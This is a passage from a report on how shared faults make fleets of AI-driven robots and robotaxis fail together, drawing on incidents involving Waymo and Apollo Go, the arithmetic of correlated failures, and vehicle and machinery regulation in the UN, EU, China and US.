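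Making humanoids weak enough to be harmless would avoid some of these difficulties. But in an interview reported by 杨 in *英伟达发布Halos软件，加速人形机器人商业化安全认证*, Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of the robot maker Agility, argues that a robot that can only touch people lightly cannot do useful work. The safety system must therefore perceive what the robot may touch or push, which again calls for AI.

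### One safety layer for many makers

Agility's robot Digit will detect people using a safety platform that other makers can also buy. NVIDIA (2026) announced the platform, Halos for Robotics, in June 2026. It combines the IGX Thor computer with an operating system, sensor connections and software for safety functions. Part of the computer, called a "safety island", has its own power supply and clock and is isolated from the processors that run AI.

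Many robot makers already buy their safety laser scanners from the same few suppliers. Sharing safety equipment can also improve safety, as with any well-tested common program. NVIDIA draws on more than 18,000 engineer-years of vehicle safety work, which no maker of a few hundred robots could match. But the classic safety layer is reliable largely because it is simple. NVIDIA's vehicle safety work includes over seven million lines of assessed code, which is harder to verify than a scanner and a stop circuit.

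One of the Halos applications gives AI control over when the conventional safety equipment operates. Driverless forklifts often crawl or stop inside a lorry's trailer because their own sensors mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles. AI software uses cameras on the building to track people and forklifts in the loading area. If the forklift is inside the trailer and the AI finds nobody in the loading area, the Halos system switches off the forklift's onboard safety system. It switches the onboard system back on when a worker enters the area.

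Another program checks for conditions in which the AI may be unreliable, such as a blocked camera, a lost connection or images unlike those the AI learned from. If it finds one, the forklift's own safety system comes back on. The safety island makes the final decision, but it relies on what the AI has detected. If the AI misses a worker kneeling behind a pallet in good light, and nothing about the image seems unusual, the island will make the wrong decision even though it is working correctly. In the original arrangement, by contrast, no failure of the AI could disable the scanner.

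The public descriptions of Halos vary in how much outside approval they claim. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* page calls the operating system "safety-certified", and Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026) reports that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had certified its core for ISO 26262. NVIDIA's own announcement uses the word "inspection" for the same work. It also shows that the assessment for robots was unfinished:

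| Part of Halos | Outside assessment as of June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Thor chip and the core of the operating system | TÜV SÜD had inspected them for ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles |
| IGX Thor computer, operating system and sensor connection | TÜV Rheinland, another testing company, was inspecting their readiness for functional safety certification |
| Trailer-loading application | TÜV Rheinland had inspected the safety concept |
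| A maker's finished robot | An outside certifier decides, after an inspection by NVIDIA's laboratory |

An inspected concept is a plan that an assessor has reviewed. The inspection doesn't certify a system in a particular warehouse. NVIDIA itself runs the laboratory in the last row. ANAB, a US accreditation board, has accredited the laboratory, whose staff check whether a maker has integrated the Halos parts correctly. The maker then takes the laboratory's certificate to an outside company such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions. NVIDIA points out that makers save time and money because they don't have to evaluate the platform from scratch. Relying on the original assessment also makes later ones less likely to find any fault it missed. More than 40 companies belong to the laboratory's programme, but membership doesn't show that a company's products contain Halos.

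The earlier estimate of 0.012 unprotected arms assumed that safety layers fail independently. That assumption does not hold if a common safety layer has a systematic fault. If the same condition triggers both the fault in the update and the fault in the safety layer, all 10,000 arms are unprotected at once.

A maker can reduce this risk by keeping a simple scanner and stop circuit that the common platform cannot switch off. But the robot will then stop more often than the platform alone would require, and customers buy the platform to avoid those stops.

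## What one shared fault does to a whole fleet

The more strongly the failures of a fleet's machines are correlated, the more of them might fail on the same morning. Even a correlation too weak to notice between two robots can greatly increase how many might fail together in a fleet of thousands.

### The same average with a wider spread

Let N be the number of machines, p the probability that any one of them fails on a given day, and ρ (rho) the correlation between the failures of any two. If the failures are independent, ρ is 0, and if all the machines always fail together, it is 1. The expected number of failures in a day is Np whatever the value of ρ. The variance, which measures how widely the daily number scatters around that average, is

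Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

The derivation counts each machine as 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. The variance of the total is the sum of the machines' own variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of machines. Each machine contributes p(1 − p), and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρp(1 − p). The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the fleet's size, so in a large fleet the covariances make up most of the variance even when ρ is small.

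Take 10,000 robots that each fail with a probability of 10⁻⁴ a day. The average is one failure a day.

| ρ | Standard deviation of daily failures | Other failures expected on a day when a given robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 101 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 1,001 |
| 1 | 100 | 9,999 |

A ρ of 0.01 means roughly that when one robot fails, any other robot has a 1% chance of failing on the same day. This is similar to a beta factor of 1%, and the ISO 13849-1 chart allows 2% between the two channels of one controller. A dependence that would be acceptable inside one robot therefore makes the spread ten times as wide across this fleet. Nobody would discover this dependence by watching two robots, because they would fail on the same day only about once in 2,700 years.

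Fleets with the same variance can still fail in very different ways. Suppose that in one fleet of 10,000 robots, a shared event stops about 100 of them every 100 days, and no robot fails otherwise. In another fleet of the same size, one robot a day fails on average, independently of the rest, and once in 2,700 years all 10,000 fail together. Both fleets average about one failure a day, and in both ρ is about 0.01. The owner of the first fleet needs a plan for shared failures that happen three or four times a year, while the owner of the second will probably never see one. The value of ρ is therefore of little use to a planner without a description of the event that produces it.

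### When the average is good enough

If every failure does the same harm whenever it happens, the harms add up and the figure for one machine is enough. A factory that loses €50 on every bracket its robots drop will lose the same amount over ten years, on average, whether the brackets fall one at a time or hundreds at once.

According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, the robotaxi company Waymo puts its cars' involvement in serious crashes 95% below that of human drivers. If the figure is right, the cars prevent many injuries, even if every remaining crash has the same cause. It would be odd to prefer human drivers because their mistakes are independent if those mistakes hurt more people.

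The average is not enough when one failure makes another worse. Suppose a robotaxi company with 10,000 cars has ten recovery crews, and a crew needs half an hour to clear a stopped car. If an average of one car stops per day and the stops are independent, more than ten will stop on the same day about once in 270,000 years. When 100 stops are spread over 100 days, each passenger waits half an hour, for a total of 50 hours. If the same 100 cars stop together, the crews need ten rounds to clear them, so the last ten passengers wait five hours and the total rises to 275 hours. This assumes that the crews can still reach the cars, but the stopped cars may block the road.

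Spare machines don't protect a fleet from a fault in a service they all share. A hospital with twenty delivery robots can easily manage without one of them. But if the planning service that all twenty depend on goes down, a spare robot of the same type won't help, because it needs that service too, and the nurses have to carry the medicines themselves.

### A clean record from before the trigger

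Correlation also reduces how much anybody can learn from a fleet's record. In one day, N correlated machines provide as much information about p as

N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 10,000 robots and a ρ of 0.01, that is 99 robots. The result can never exceed 1/ρ, here 100, so buying another 10,000 robots would add almost nothing. The earlier calculation in which a fleet needed only nine months to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour took independence for granted.

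The error is worst when the shared trigger has not yet occurred. Suppose all 10,000 robots work in one city, and a power cut that stops them all comes during working hours about once in ten years. There is a 90% chance that the first year passes without one. If it does, the robots will have run for 40 million hours without a failure, and the usual statistical rule will give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The actual rate from power cuts alone is one failure in 40,000 hours, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is more than 300 times as high. The estimate is wrong for every robot because all 40 million hours come from the same year of the city's power supply.

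### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's cars encountered a trigger of this kind on Saturday 20 December 2025, when a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars requested confirmation in a short time that a backlog built up, and some waited in already full streets. As the outage went on, Waymo paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

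Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it had fewer cars, and says they had worked well in smaller outages. Queueing arithmetic suggests why a larger outage was different. Suppose 40 people handle requests from 800 cars and spend 30 seconds on each, so together they can answer 80 a minute. (These numbers are invented, since Waymo's account includes none for its staff.) On an ordinary day, each car sends a request every 20 minutes, and the staff immediately answer the resulting 40 requests a minute. If a small outage causes a quarter of the cars to send one every five minutes, the total rises to 70 a minute, which the staff can still handle. If an outage affects all the cars, they send 160 requests a minute at first, and the queue grows until about 400 cars are waiting at any moment, each for about five minutes.

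Up to 80 requests a minute, the cars barely affect one another. Beyond that, each request delays the other cars, and their failures become correlated even though each car behaves as it would on its own. A test of one car at a dark junction, with an operator ready to answer, would have shown no problem.

Waymo's account therefore describes an outside event, the power cut, that affected many cars at once, and an overloaded support service. It reports no case of a car misjudging a dark traffic signal, so it is not evidence of an AI decision fault. Waymo wrote the account itself and does not say how many cars stopped or how long they waited. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut disrupted mobile phone networks, which Waymo does not mention. A car without a connection cannot get an answer from support staff, however many are on duty. Axios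 also raises the possibility of hundreds of robotaxis freezing after an earthquake, flood or fire, when a city is least able to cope with them.

Photographs from that Saturday showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as independent. An operator who sees one car's cameras can confirm that the car may proceed, but it remains blocked if the car in front is waiting for a different operator.

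Waymo's remedy was to send all its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", with fewer requests to staff. This reduces the staff's workload, but it also means fewer checks by people, who do not share the driving software's faults. If the software misjudges some kind of dark junction, every car will make the same mistake, and fewer people will be in a position to stop it.

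### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, stalled in the middle of roads across Wuhan, some of them on ring roads and elevated roads. The number is uncertain. AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu lists at least 100, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) gives between 80 and 100, and 김's *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (2026) cites Chinese reports of several dozen. Police said that nobody was injured, though both 김 and 凤凰网 report that other vehicles rear-ended stopped robotaxis.

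The police notice gave a "system failure" as the preliminary finding and left the cause to further investigation, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). A customer service agent told one passenger it was a network fault. The July article from 凤凰网 states, without giving a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their "minimum risk strategy", a stop on the spot. An unnamed industry insider quoted by FintecDaily also thought a safety self-check had probably stopped the cars, but offered this as a guess.

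Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that it was looking for the root cause and would publish the result. In September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed what caused the failure or how it had changed the system. Many cars are known to have stopped on one evening because of something they had in common. A back-end failure is the most likely explanation, because it would explain the simultaneous stops and fits the customer service agent's remark. There is no evidence that the driving model misread a road, and without Baidu's findings nobody outside the company can rule out a bad update.

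If the cloud explanation is right, each car did what its designers intended. Stopping is reasonable when one car loses its connection, but it became hazardous on an elevated road when a hundred cars had stopped in the city. A draft mandatory Chinese standard, completed on 16 June, would require an automated driving system to use its own on-board software to handle unstable communication instead of relying on remote assistance.

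The rescue also went roughly as the example with ten recovery crews would suggest. In one car, the screen showed that staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds and left through a door that still opened. According to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), the system repeatedly cut off another passenger's emergency calls, and it took more than 20 calls to the official number to reach anyone. One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before traffic police helped. Baidu had presumably planned for a few stranded cars at a time, as any company would if it looked only at the failure rate of one car.

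FintecDaily cites Baidu's figure of more than 240 million fully driverless kilometres by the second quarter of 2026. Over that distance, 100 stops is one every 2.4 million kilometres, which would have looked like an excellent rate. A taxi that drives 100,000 kilometres a year would stop like this once in 24 years.

Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service the next day. China also suspended its authorisation of robotaxis for several months. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reported on 23 July that the authorisation was in force again, and describes the suspension as applying to robotaxis in China generally. If so, one company's failure held up competitors whose cars had no connection to Baidu's cloud. Apollo Go cars returned to three outlying districts of Wuhan at the beginning of August. Users in the economic development zone could book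 and complete rides, but some in Caidian district waited a long time without a car accepting the order.

### One flooded road and 3,791 cars

Waymo's recall filings describe faults in the driving software itself. Each recall is a formal report of a safety defect, together with a remedy, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo owns all its cars and can change their software remotely, so a recall does not bring them into a workshop.

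In the clearest case, an empty Waymo reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because of this one event and estimated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that 100% of them had the defect. A recall for a badly made part usually concerns a fraction of the vehicles, but Waymo knew from the first event that all of them would respond to such a flood in the same way.

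The car correctly detected the water on the road, but its software responded incorrectly. A second camera or radar would have confirmed the water was there without changing the outcome.

A shared program also lets a company change how a whole fleet drives within a day of one car's mistake, which thousands of human drivers could not do after one driver's mistake. According to the filing, on the day of the event Waymo barred all 3,791 cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding, using weather controls and map changes. Its safety board decided on the recall four days later. The restriction was an interim measure, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

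### Roadworks in Phoenix and the Bay Area

The next recall was over freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one Waymo drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix on 11 April, and five did so on 19 April. The company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the incidents on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until it had put better closure information in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

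Twelve of these thirteen events fell on two days. If the events were independent and occurred at the average rate of one every three days, the chance of seven or more on any given day would be less than one in ten million. This calculation is rough, because Waymo also mentions other events without saying how many, but chance clearly doesn't explain the clustering. Presumably several cars came to the same roadworks and made the same mistake. The software was identical every day, but the shared fault produced a cluster of incidents only when cars met a particular arrangement of cones and signs.

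Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. All 3,871 recalled cars had these decision and perception faults in their automated driving system. The filing does not show whether the faults lay in a trained model or in rules that programmers had written. Its field for describing the cause is blank, as it is in the report on flooding. The cases are good evidence of a shared fault in AI driving software, but weaker evidence about trained models in particular.

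Waymo mentioned no collisions or injuries in the filing, although the cars drove at speed through the closed lanes. Its safety board decided on the recall on 8 June, and the company began sending out new software on 16 June. The software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, had updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June, and filed the report on 2 July.

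### When the remedy has a gap too

The update did not solve the problem. Between 1 October and 6 November 2026, Waymo cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents, according to Rivers, and in another three on 9 November. On 19 November Waymo filed another recall, this time covering 4,488 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of the driving system, apparently the entire fleet. With it, Waymo filed a recall of the same number of cars for a fault in how they respond to hand signals.

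| Recall | Vehicles | Events reported | Harm reported | State of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, flooded roads | 3,791 | 1 | None mentioned; the car was empty | Interim restrictions from the day of the event |
| July 2026, freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 listed, and others | None mentioned | Software update complete on 29 June |
| November 2026, closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 | No collisions or injuries | No freeway driving while Waymo develops a remedy |
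| November 2026, hand signals | 4,488 | 1 collision | Injuries not stated | Software update complete on 6 November |

界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026) reports that a car with the hand-signal fault would stop when an officer told it to but might not stay stopped. In the collision behind the recall, the car was following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A human driver would probably assume the officer was still there. The recall covered software older than an update of 17 September, and Waymo completed the change on 6 November. If the September update was the remedy, it took about seven weeks to reach the whole fleet, compared with two weeks in June.

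Waymo's remedy for a fault around school buses may also have left a gap. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that cars which had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights could set off again before the lights went out. In describing the defect, the company noted that it had designed the software to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles, so setting off early may have been a side effect of a feature that was useful elsewhere. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the software update had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, and the inquiry covers nearly 3,000 cars.

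When an update goes to every car, the company has no comparison group. If Waymo had temporarily kept some cars on the old software, it could have compared how often each version passed school buses, but cars with a known fault would have stayed on the road. It could also have tried the new version on a small number of cars first. The filings describe when the updates began and ended, but not whether Waymo ran such a trial in between.

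### California's freeway ban

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) responded to the November events before Waymo filed its recalls. On 11 November it restricted the company's permit, barring its driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" after two incidents in the Bay Area. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. On Highway 280, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic and, according to Rivers, briefly drove onto the shoulder to do so. Waymo replied that the Burlingame events involved no collisions or injuries.

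Eleven incidents among 4,488 cars in 40 days is a low rate per car, about one per 16,000 car-days, or one every 45 years for an average car. The rate on freeways is higher, since many of the cars were not on freeways on any given day. The DMV based its decision on "recurring incursions" into places where people were working, which continued despite earlier corrective measures. A crew that has closed a lane with cones may be able to get out of the way of one car. When three cars come through, the first gives the crew some warning, but the cones will not stop the other two either, because they run the same software.

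The order applied only in California, but Waymo took its cars off freeways in every market where it had offered freeway rides, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. This was consistent with Waymo's filings, because its cars in Phoenix and Burlingame run the same software. The company had already halted freeway rides in California once that year. Passengers far from any roadworks lost the service, which is a drawback of running one program in every car even when nobody is hurt.

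### Machines with many owners

All these failures happened on public roads, where bystanders film stopped cars and anyone can read recall filings. They cannot show how often similar failures occur among factory, warehouse or service robots, whose stoppages mostly happen inside private buildings. If a planner failure stopped two hundred driverless trucks in a warehouse, they would block no ambulance, and the main harm would likely be lost work, or injuries if staff climbed in among the trucks to fetch goods by hand. A shared decision fault would be more like the roadworks cases. If a pallet supplier changed its wrapping film and a shared perception module could no longer recognise a person standing behind the film, robots at many sites could fail within days of the delivery.

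Waymo could determine exactly which cars to recall because, as it told NHTSA, it owned all of them and had information about the software on each one. It could also restrict thousands of them on the afternoon of the first flood. When several manufacturers build the same perception module into different robots and sell them to hundreds of warehouses, no single company has a list of all the robots that use it.

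## Approval, monitoring and recall of automated vehicles

In the European Union, Japan and China, a carmaker cannot sell a vehicle until an authority has approved its design. The approval covers every vehicle built to that design, and the newest rules for automated vehicles also require the maker to keep reporting how the vehicles perform on the road. The US federal government does not approve designs in advance, but it can make a company repair every vehicle with the same defect. Both systems come closer than the machinery standards to dealing with a whole fleet.

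### The two UN regulations

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a United Nations body, adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving systems. Such a system is the hardware and software that do all the driving, at least on certain roads or in certain weather. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where authorities approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) is for members of a different treaty, including the United States, Canada and China.

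*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that under Regulation 185, a maker with approval from one participating country can sell the vehicle in the others without further approval, while GTR 26 has no legal force until a country writes it into its own law. In Canada, which does not approve vehicles before sale, makers would then certify for themselves that their vehicles comply.

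Regulation 185 is not in force yet either. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that the new rules would take effect about a month after the vote, but the treaty behind Regulation 185 gives its members time to object. The United Nations (2026) notified them on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 and take effect the same day. It will not bind countries that object.

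### What the maker has to show

Regulation 185 applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules depend less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the maker's safety management system, its safety case and its monitoring of vehicles in service (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026, a database record with extracts from the UN meetings).

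A safety management system is the set of audited procedures a company uses to find risks, assign responsibility for them, train its staff and learn from incidents. According to Sandhu and colleagues, the obligations extend to suppliers, software developers and service providers, so an audit could cover a company that sells a perception module or runs a remote support centre, which a PFH calculation for one machine would not.

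The safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence, as Connected Automated Driving, a European website on automated driving research, describes it. Suppose a maker claims that its car will not hit someone kneeling beside a broken-down vehicle at night. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 5 m/s², the car needs

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² ÷ (2 × 5) ≈ 26 metres

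to stop. The maker would argue that the system reliably detects a kneeling person from further away than that. The evidence has to come from simulation, closed tracks and public roads, and the simulation tools must themselves meet criteria for credibility.

Assessors then run their own tests. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lets them choose situations inside, at the edge of or outside the conditions the maker designed the system for. If the system helped cause a collision during testing, the maker would have to find the cause and show that it had dealt with the problem before the system could be approved. The guidance explains the regulations without adding obligations, and WP.29 is due to adopt it in March 2027.

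The overall target is for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The guidance treats this as a general concept and leaves makers to explain how they apply it. Because the comparison is with one driver, the target concerns the average safety of a vehicle, not how failures are spread over the fleet.

A maker could include a claim about the fleet in its safety case, for example that its cars will not block ambulances if the support centre fails. An authority could probably require one, because the maker has to show that the system presents no unreasonable risk. But neither has much reason to think of such a claim when the safety target is based on one driver.

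The regulations also assume that the software does not change how it drives by learning on the road. All copies of a version therefore stay the same and share the same faults, as they do under the similar restriction in ISO/IEC TR 5469.

If two carmakers buy the same driving system, each apparently has it assessed as part of its own vehicle. British officials said that approving driving systems separately from vehicles would, among other benefits, reduce repeated assessments. The idea was still under discussion in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A repeated assessment may catch a fault that the earlier one missed. However, an authority approving one maker's car has no obvious need to find out how many other vehicles use the same system.

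### Failures, stops and lost connections

When a system fails or meets conditions it cannot handle, it has to bring the vehicle to a "mitigated risk condition", normally a stop. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an account by a vehicle security company, explains that some systems first ask a person in the car to take over, and the system stops the car if that person does not respond. Systems without such a person have to stop the car on their own.

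Because the regulations set no fixed performance figures, the maker has to justify its use of redundancy in the safety case. If a second computer is supposed to stop the car when the first one fails, the maker presumably has to argue that a single cause will not disable both. This is the same problem as two channels that share one model, and the maker has no points list, which could either help or mislead it.

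The place where a car stops matters more when many cars stop together. A Canadian proposal for clearer wording, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), gives the lane, the shoulder and a parking spot as examples of stopping places. In July 2026, the group finishing the guidance decided that a system fails to reach the mitigated risk condition if it does not reach a safe state in the way the maker's safety case describes. The group removed text about the choice of stopping place and postponed deciding what to do when that choice contributes to a collision. A car that stops in the middle of an elevated road, as some did in Wuhan, could therefore count as having worked correctly if its maker's safety case described that response.

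Regulation 185 prohibits a system from unreasonably disrupting traffic, and a hundred cars blocking a ring road surely do that. But the examples in the draft guidance each involve a single car joining a main road, slowing for a traffic light or waiting to turn. To apply the rule to a mass stop, an authority would have to decide whether stops that are each reasonable can together disrupt traffic unreasonably.

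The regulation covers the loss of remote support in less detail. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination. The drafting group has listed remote assistance and connectivity among the subjects the first version does not address. A car that gets no answer from support staff presumably still has to reach a safe stop. If every car in a city did so by stopping where it was, the result would be the same as in Wuhan.

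Remote termination means switching off the driving system from a distance. Every vehicle must allow it, and the system must then stay off until somebody restores the authorisation. It is an effective remedy for a shared fault because it can keep a whole fleet from driving before engineers have found the cause. But British officials list remote termination among the reasons a vehicle may have to fall back to a stop, so a company that switched off all its cars during rush hour would cause a mass stop. An attacker or a careless employee with access to the command could do the same. The officials also found no provisions for switching a system back on after a fault has been cleared.

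No provision of Regulation 185 or GTR 26 is known to deal with many vehicles failing at once. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed an amendment that would add an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures, which strongly suggests that the adopted text does not require one.

### Reports from vehicles in service

Once the vehicles are on the road, their maker must report collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents, unauthorised modifications and any driving outside the conditions it designed the system for. Sandhu and colleagues write that the maker must report critical events promptly and sometimes file a second report within 30 days. The maker also submits safety data every year.

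Another reportable event is an active system needing remote interaction to get through a driving situation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records that the drafters decided to give no guidance on this item. The confirmation requests that overwhelmed Waymo's staff in San Francisco seem to qualify. If an authority saw requests rise with every small power cut, it could ask what would happen in a large one. This may be the most useful item on the list for anyone concerned about fleets, because it can reveal a shared dependence before anything goes wrong.

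Reports also make it possible to connect accidents months apart in different countries, because the maker collects them for all its vehicles. But two makers that use the same software would report separately, perhaps to different authorities. Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the authorities' competences also covered countries that accept another country's approval. The British delegate answered that it concerned only the authority that grants the approval.

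*After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) described the safety assessment of automated vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational".

### The EU regulation and the Chinese standard

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. The maker must describe the functions outside the vehicle that the system needs, such as a back-end service, and the conditions in which the vehicle requests help from a remote operator. The operator may confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary vehicle has proposed but may not drive the vehicle. The "critical scenarios" that assessors consider include connection problems.

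The 2022 text also defines an identification number for the software relevant to the approval. This number would help an authority find all vehicles with a faulty version, at least within one maker's range.

Its definitions of risk suit a mass stop, in which many vehicles stop at once, less well. A "minimal risk condition" is a stable stop that makes a crash less likely, and "unreasonable risk" compares the danger to occupants and other road users with that from a manually driven vehicle. A heart patient at home whose ambulance is stuck behind stopped robotaxis is neither an occupant nor a road user. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026. Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to add Regulation 185 to its approval system soon.

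China published its first mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes it as a legally binding minimum for market access from 1 July 2027. The standard covers Level 3 systems, which need a driver ready to take over, and Level 4 systems, which do not. It excludes automated parking. According to Xiao and Ge's *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (2026), it replaces a voluntary standard from 2024.

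The Chinese delegate told the UN drafting body that China's rules build on the draft of GTR 26 and add more detailed provisions. IGARR's March summary, *China* (2026), lists a safety case assessment, conformity tests and maintenance requirements. This is broadly the UN approach with more weight on testing.

China appears to go further than the UN on remote assistance. TechNode lists remote assistance among the subjects of the final standard, while the contents list in Code of China's *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024) has no chapter on it. The public summaries do not give the new requirements. If the final standard keeps the June draft's rule on unstable communication, a car that loses its connection will have to do more than wait for help. The rule applies to each car individually, but it would also reduce the number of cars in a fleet that stop together. The summaries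 mention no requirement for the fleet as a whole.

### How a US recall works

American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and federal guidance on automated driving is voluntary, so the main federal control over driving software is the recall. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, is taking comments on a new version of the guidance until July 2027.

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, a defect can be in a vehicle's performance as well as in its parts or materials. Software that drives a car into floodwater can be defective even if no part has broken and the car meets every federal standard. The defect also has to create an unreasonable risk of accidents or injuries.

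Usually the company itself decides that a defect exists. It then has five working days to report the defect to NHTSA, and it must tell the owners and provide a free remedy. NHTSA can also open an investigation, for example after complaints or crash reports, and demand data from the company. If the investigators find a safety defect, they normally ask for a recall first. If the company refuses, the agency can make a formal decision and order the recall after hearing the company's side. Companies can challenge the order in court, but most agree to a recall long before that.

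The company's report states how many vehicles the recall covers and what share probably has the defect. For a badly welded part, the share may be 1%, and the company recalls the other 99% because it cannot tell from the outside which vehicles have the defect. With software, engineers can replay the recorded sensor data from one incident to see whether the program repeats the mistake. If it does, every car with that version has the defect, as in Waymo's recall over flooded roads, and no authority has to establish that the failures are correlated.

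If several carmakers use the same defective part, the rules also require the supplier to report on the part and each carmaker to report on its own vehicles. The carmakers may still act at different times. Honda began recalling cars with dangerous Takata airbag inflators in 2008, while Toyota, Nissan and Mazda began in 2013. A software supplier should be able to trace a faulty version much faster if it knows which vehicles run it.

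A company can send out a remedy without NHTSA's approval. NHTSA can investigate afterwards whether the remedy worked, as it is doing with Waymo's update to how its vehicles behave around school buses.

### How quickly a company has to react

A recall needs evidence of a defect, and for an unknown fault in driving software the evidence normally comes from the road. Suppose a fault causes a dangerous error once in 100,000 car-days. With N cars and T days between the first error and a restriction on the fleet, the expected number of further errors is

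N × T ÷ 100,000.

| Cars in the fleet | Average wait for the first error | Further errors in 1 day | In 5 days | In 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 25 days | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 40,000 | 2.5 days | 0.4 | 2 | 12 |
| 400,000 | 6 hours | 4 | 20 | 120 |

If the operator of a fleet about the size of Waymo's waits five days to react to an error, the fleet will probably not have a second one in that time. A fleet a hundred times larger would have about twenty more, so its operator has to react a hundred times as fast to keep the number of further errors the same.

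US reporting deadlines do not vary with the size of the fleet. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes that involve automated vehicles. A Federal Register notice sets a five-day deadline for the most severe crashes and a monthly one for less severe crashes. A company can restrict its own cars before these deadlines, as Waymo did on the day of the flood. But if several makers use the same software, the reporting delay matters to the other makers, because they may first hear of the problem through the agency.

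The order also covers only crashes. If a thousand cars stopped in the road and nobody ran into them, the order would not require a report. The UN rules would at least require one for any car that had needed remote interaction.

Even a fast reaction comes too late if the trigger affects every car in the same hour. NHTSA could still require the company to prevent a repetition, but only if the cause counts as a vehicle defect. A car that cannot cross a dark junction without help might have such a defect. It is less clear that the law would cover an understaffed support centre, since the centre is not part of any car.

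## European machinery law and the supplier of a shared AI component

In the European Union, a warehouse robot is machinery. From 20 January 2027, it will come under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive and excludes road vehicles. Recall law for cars does not cover warehouse robots.

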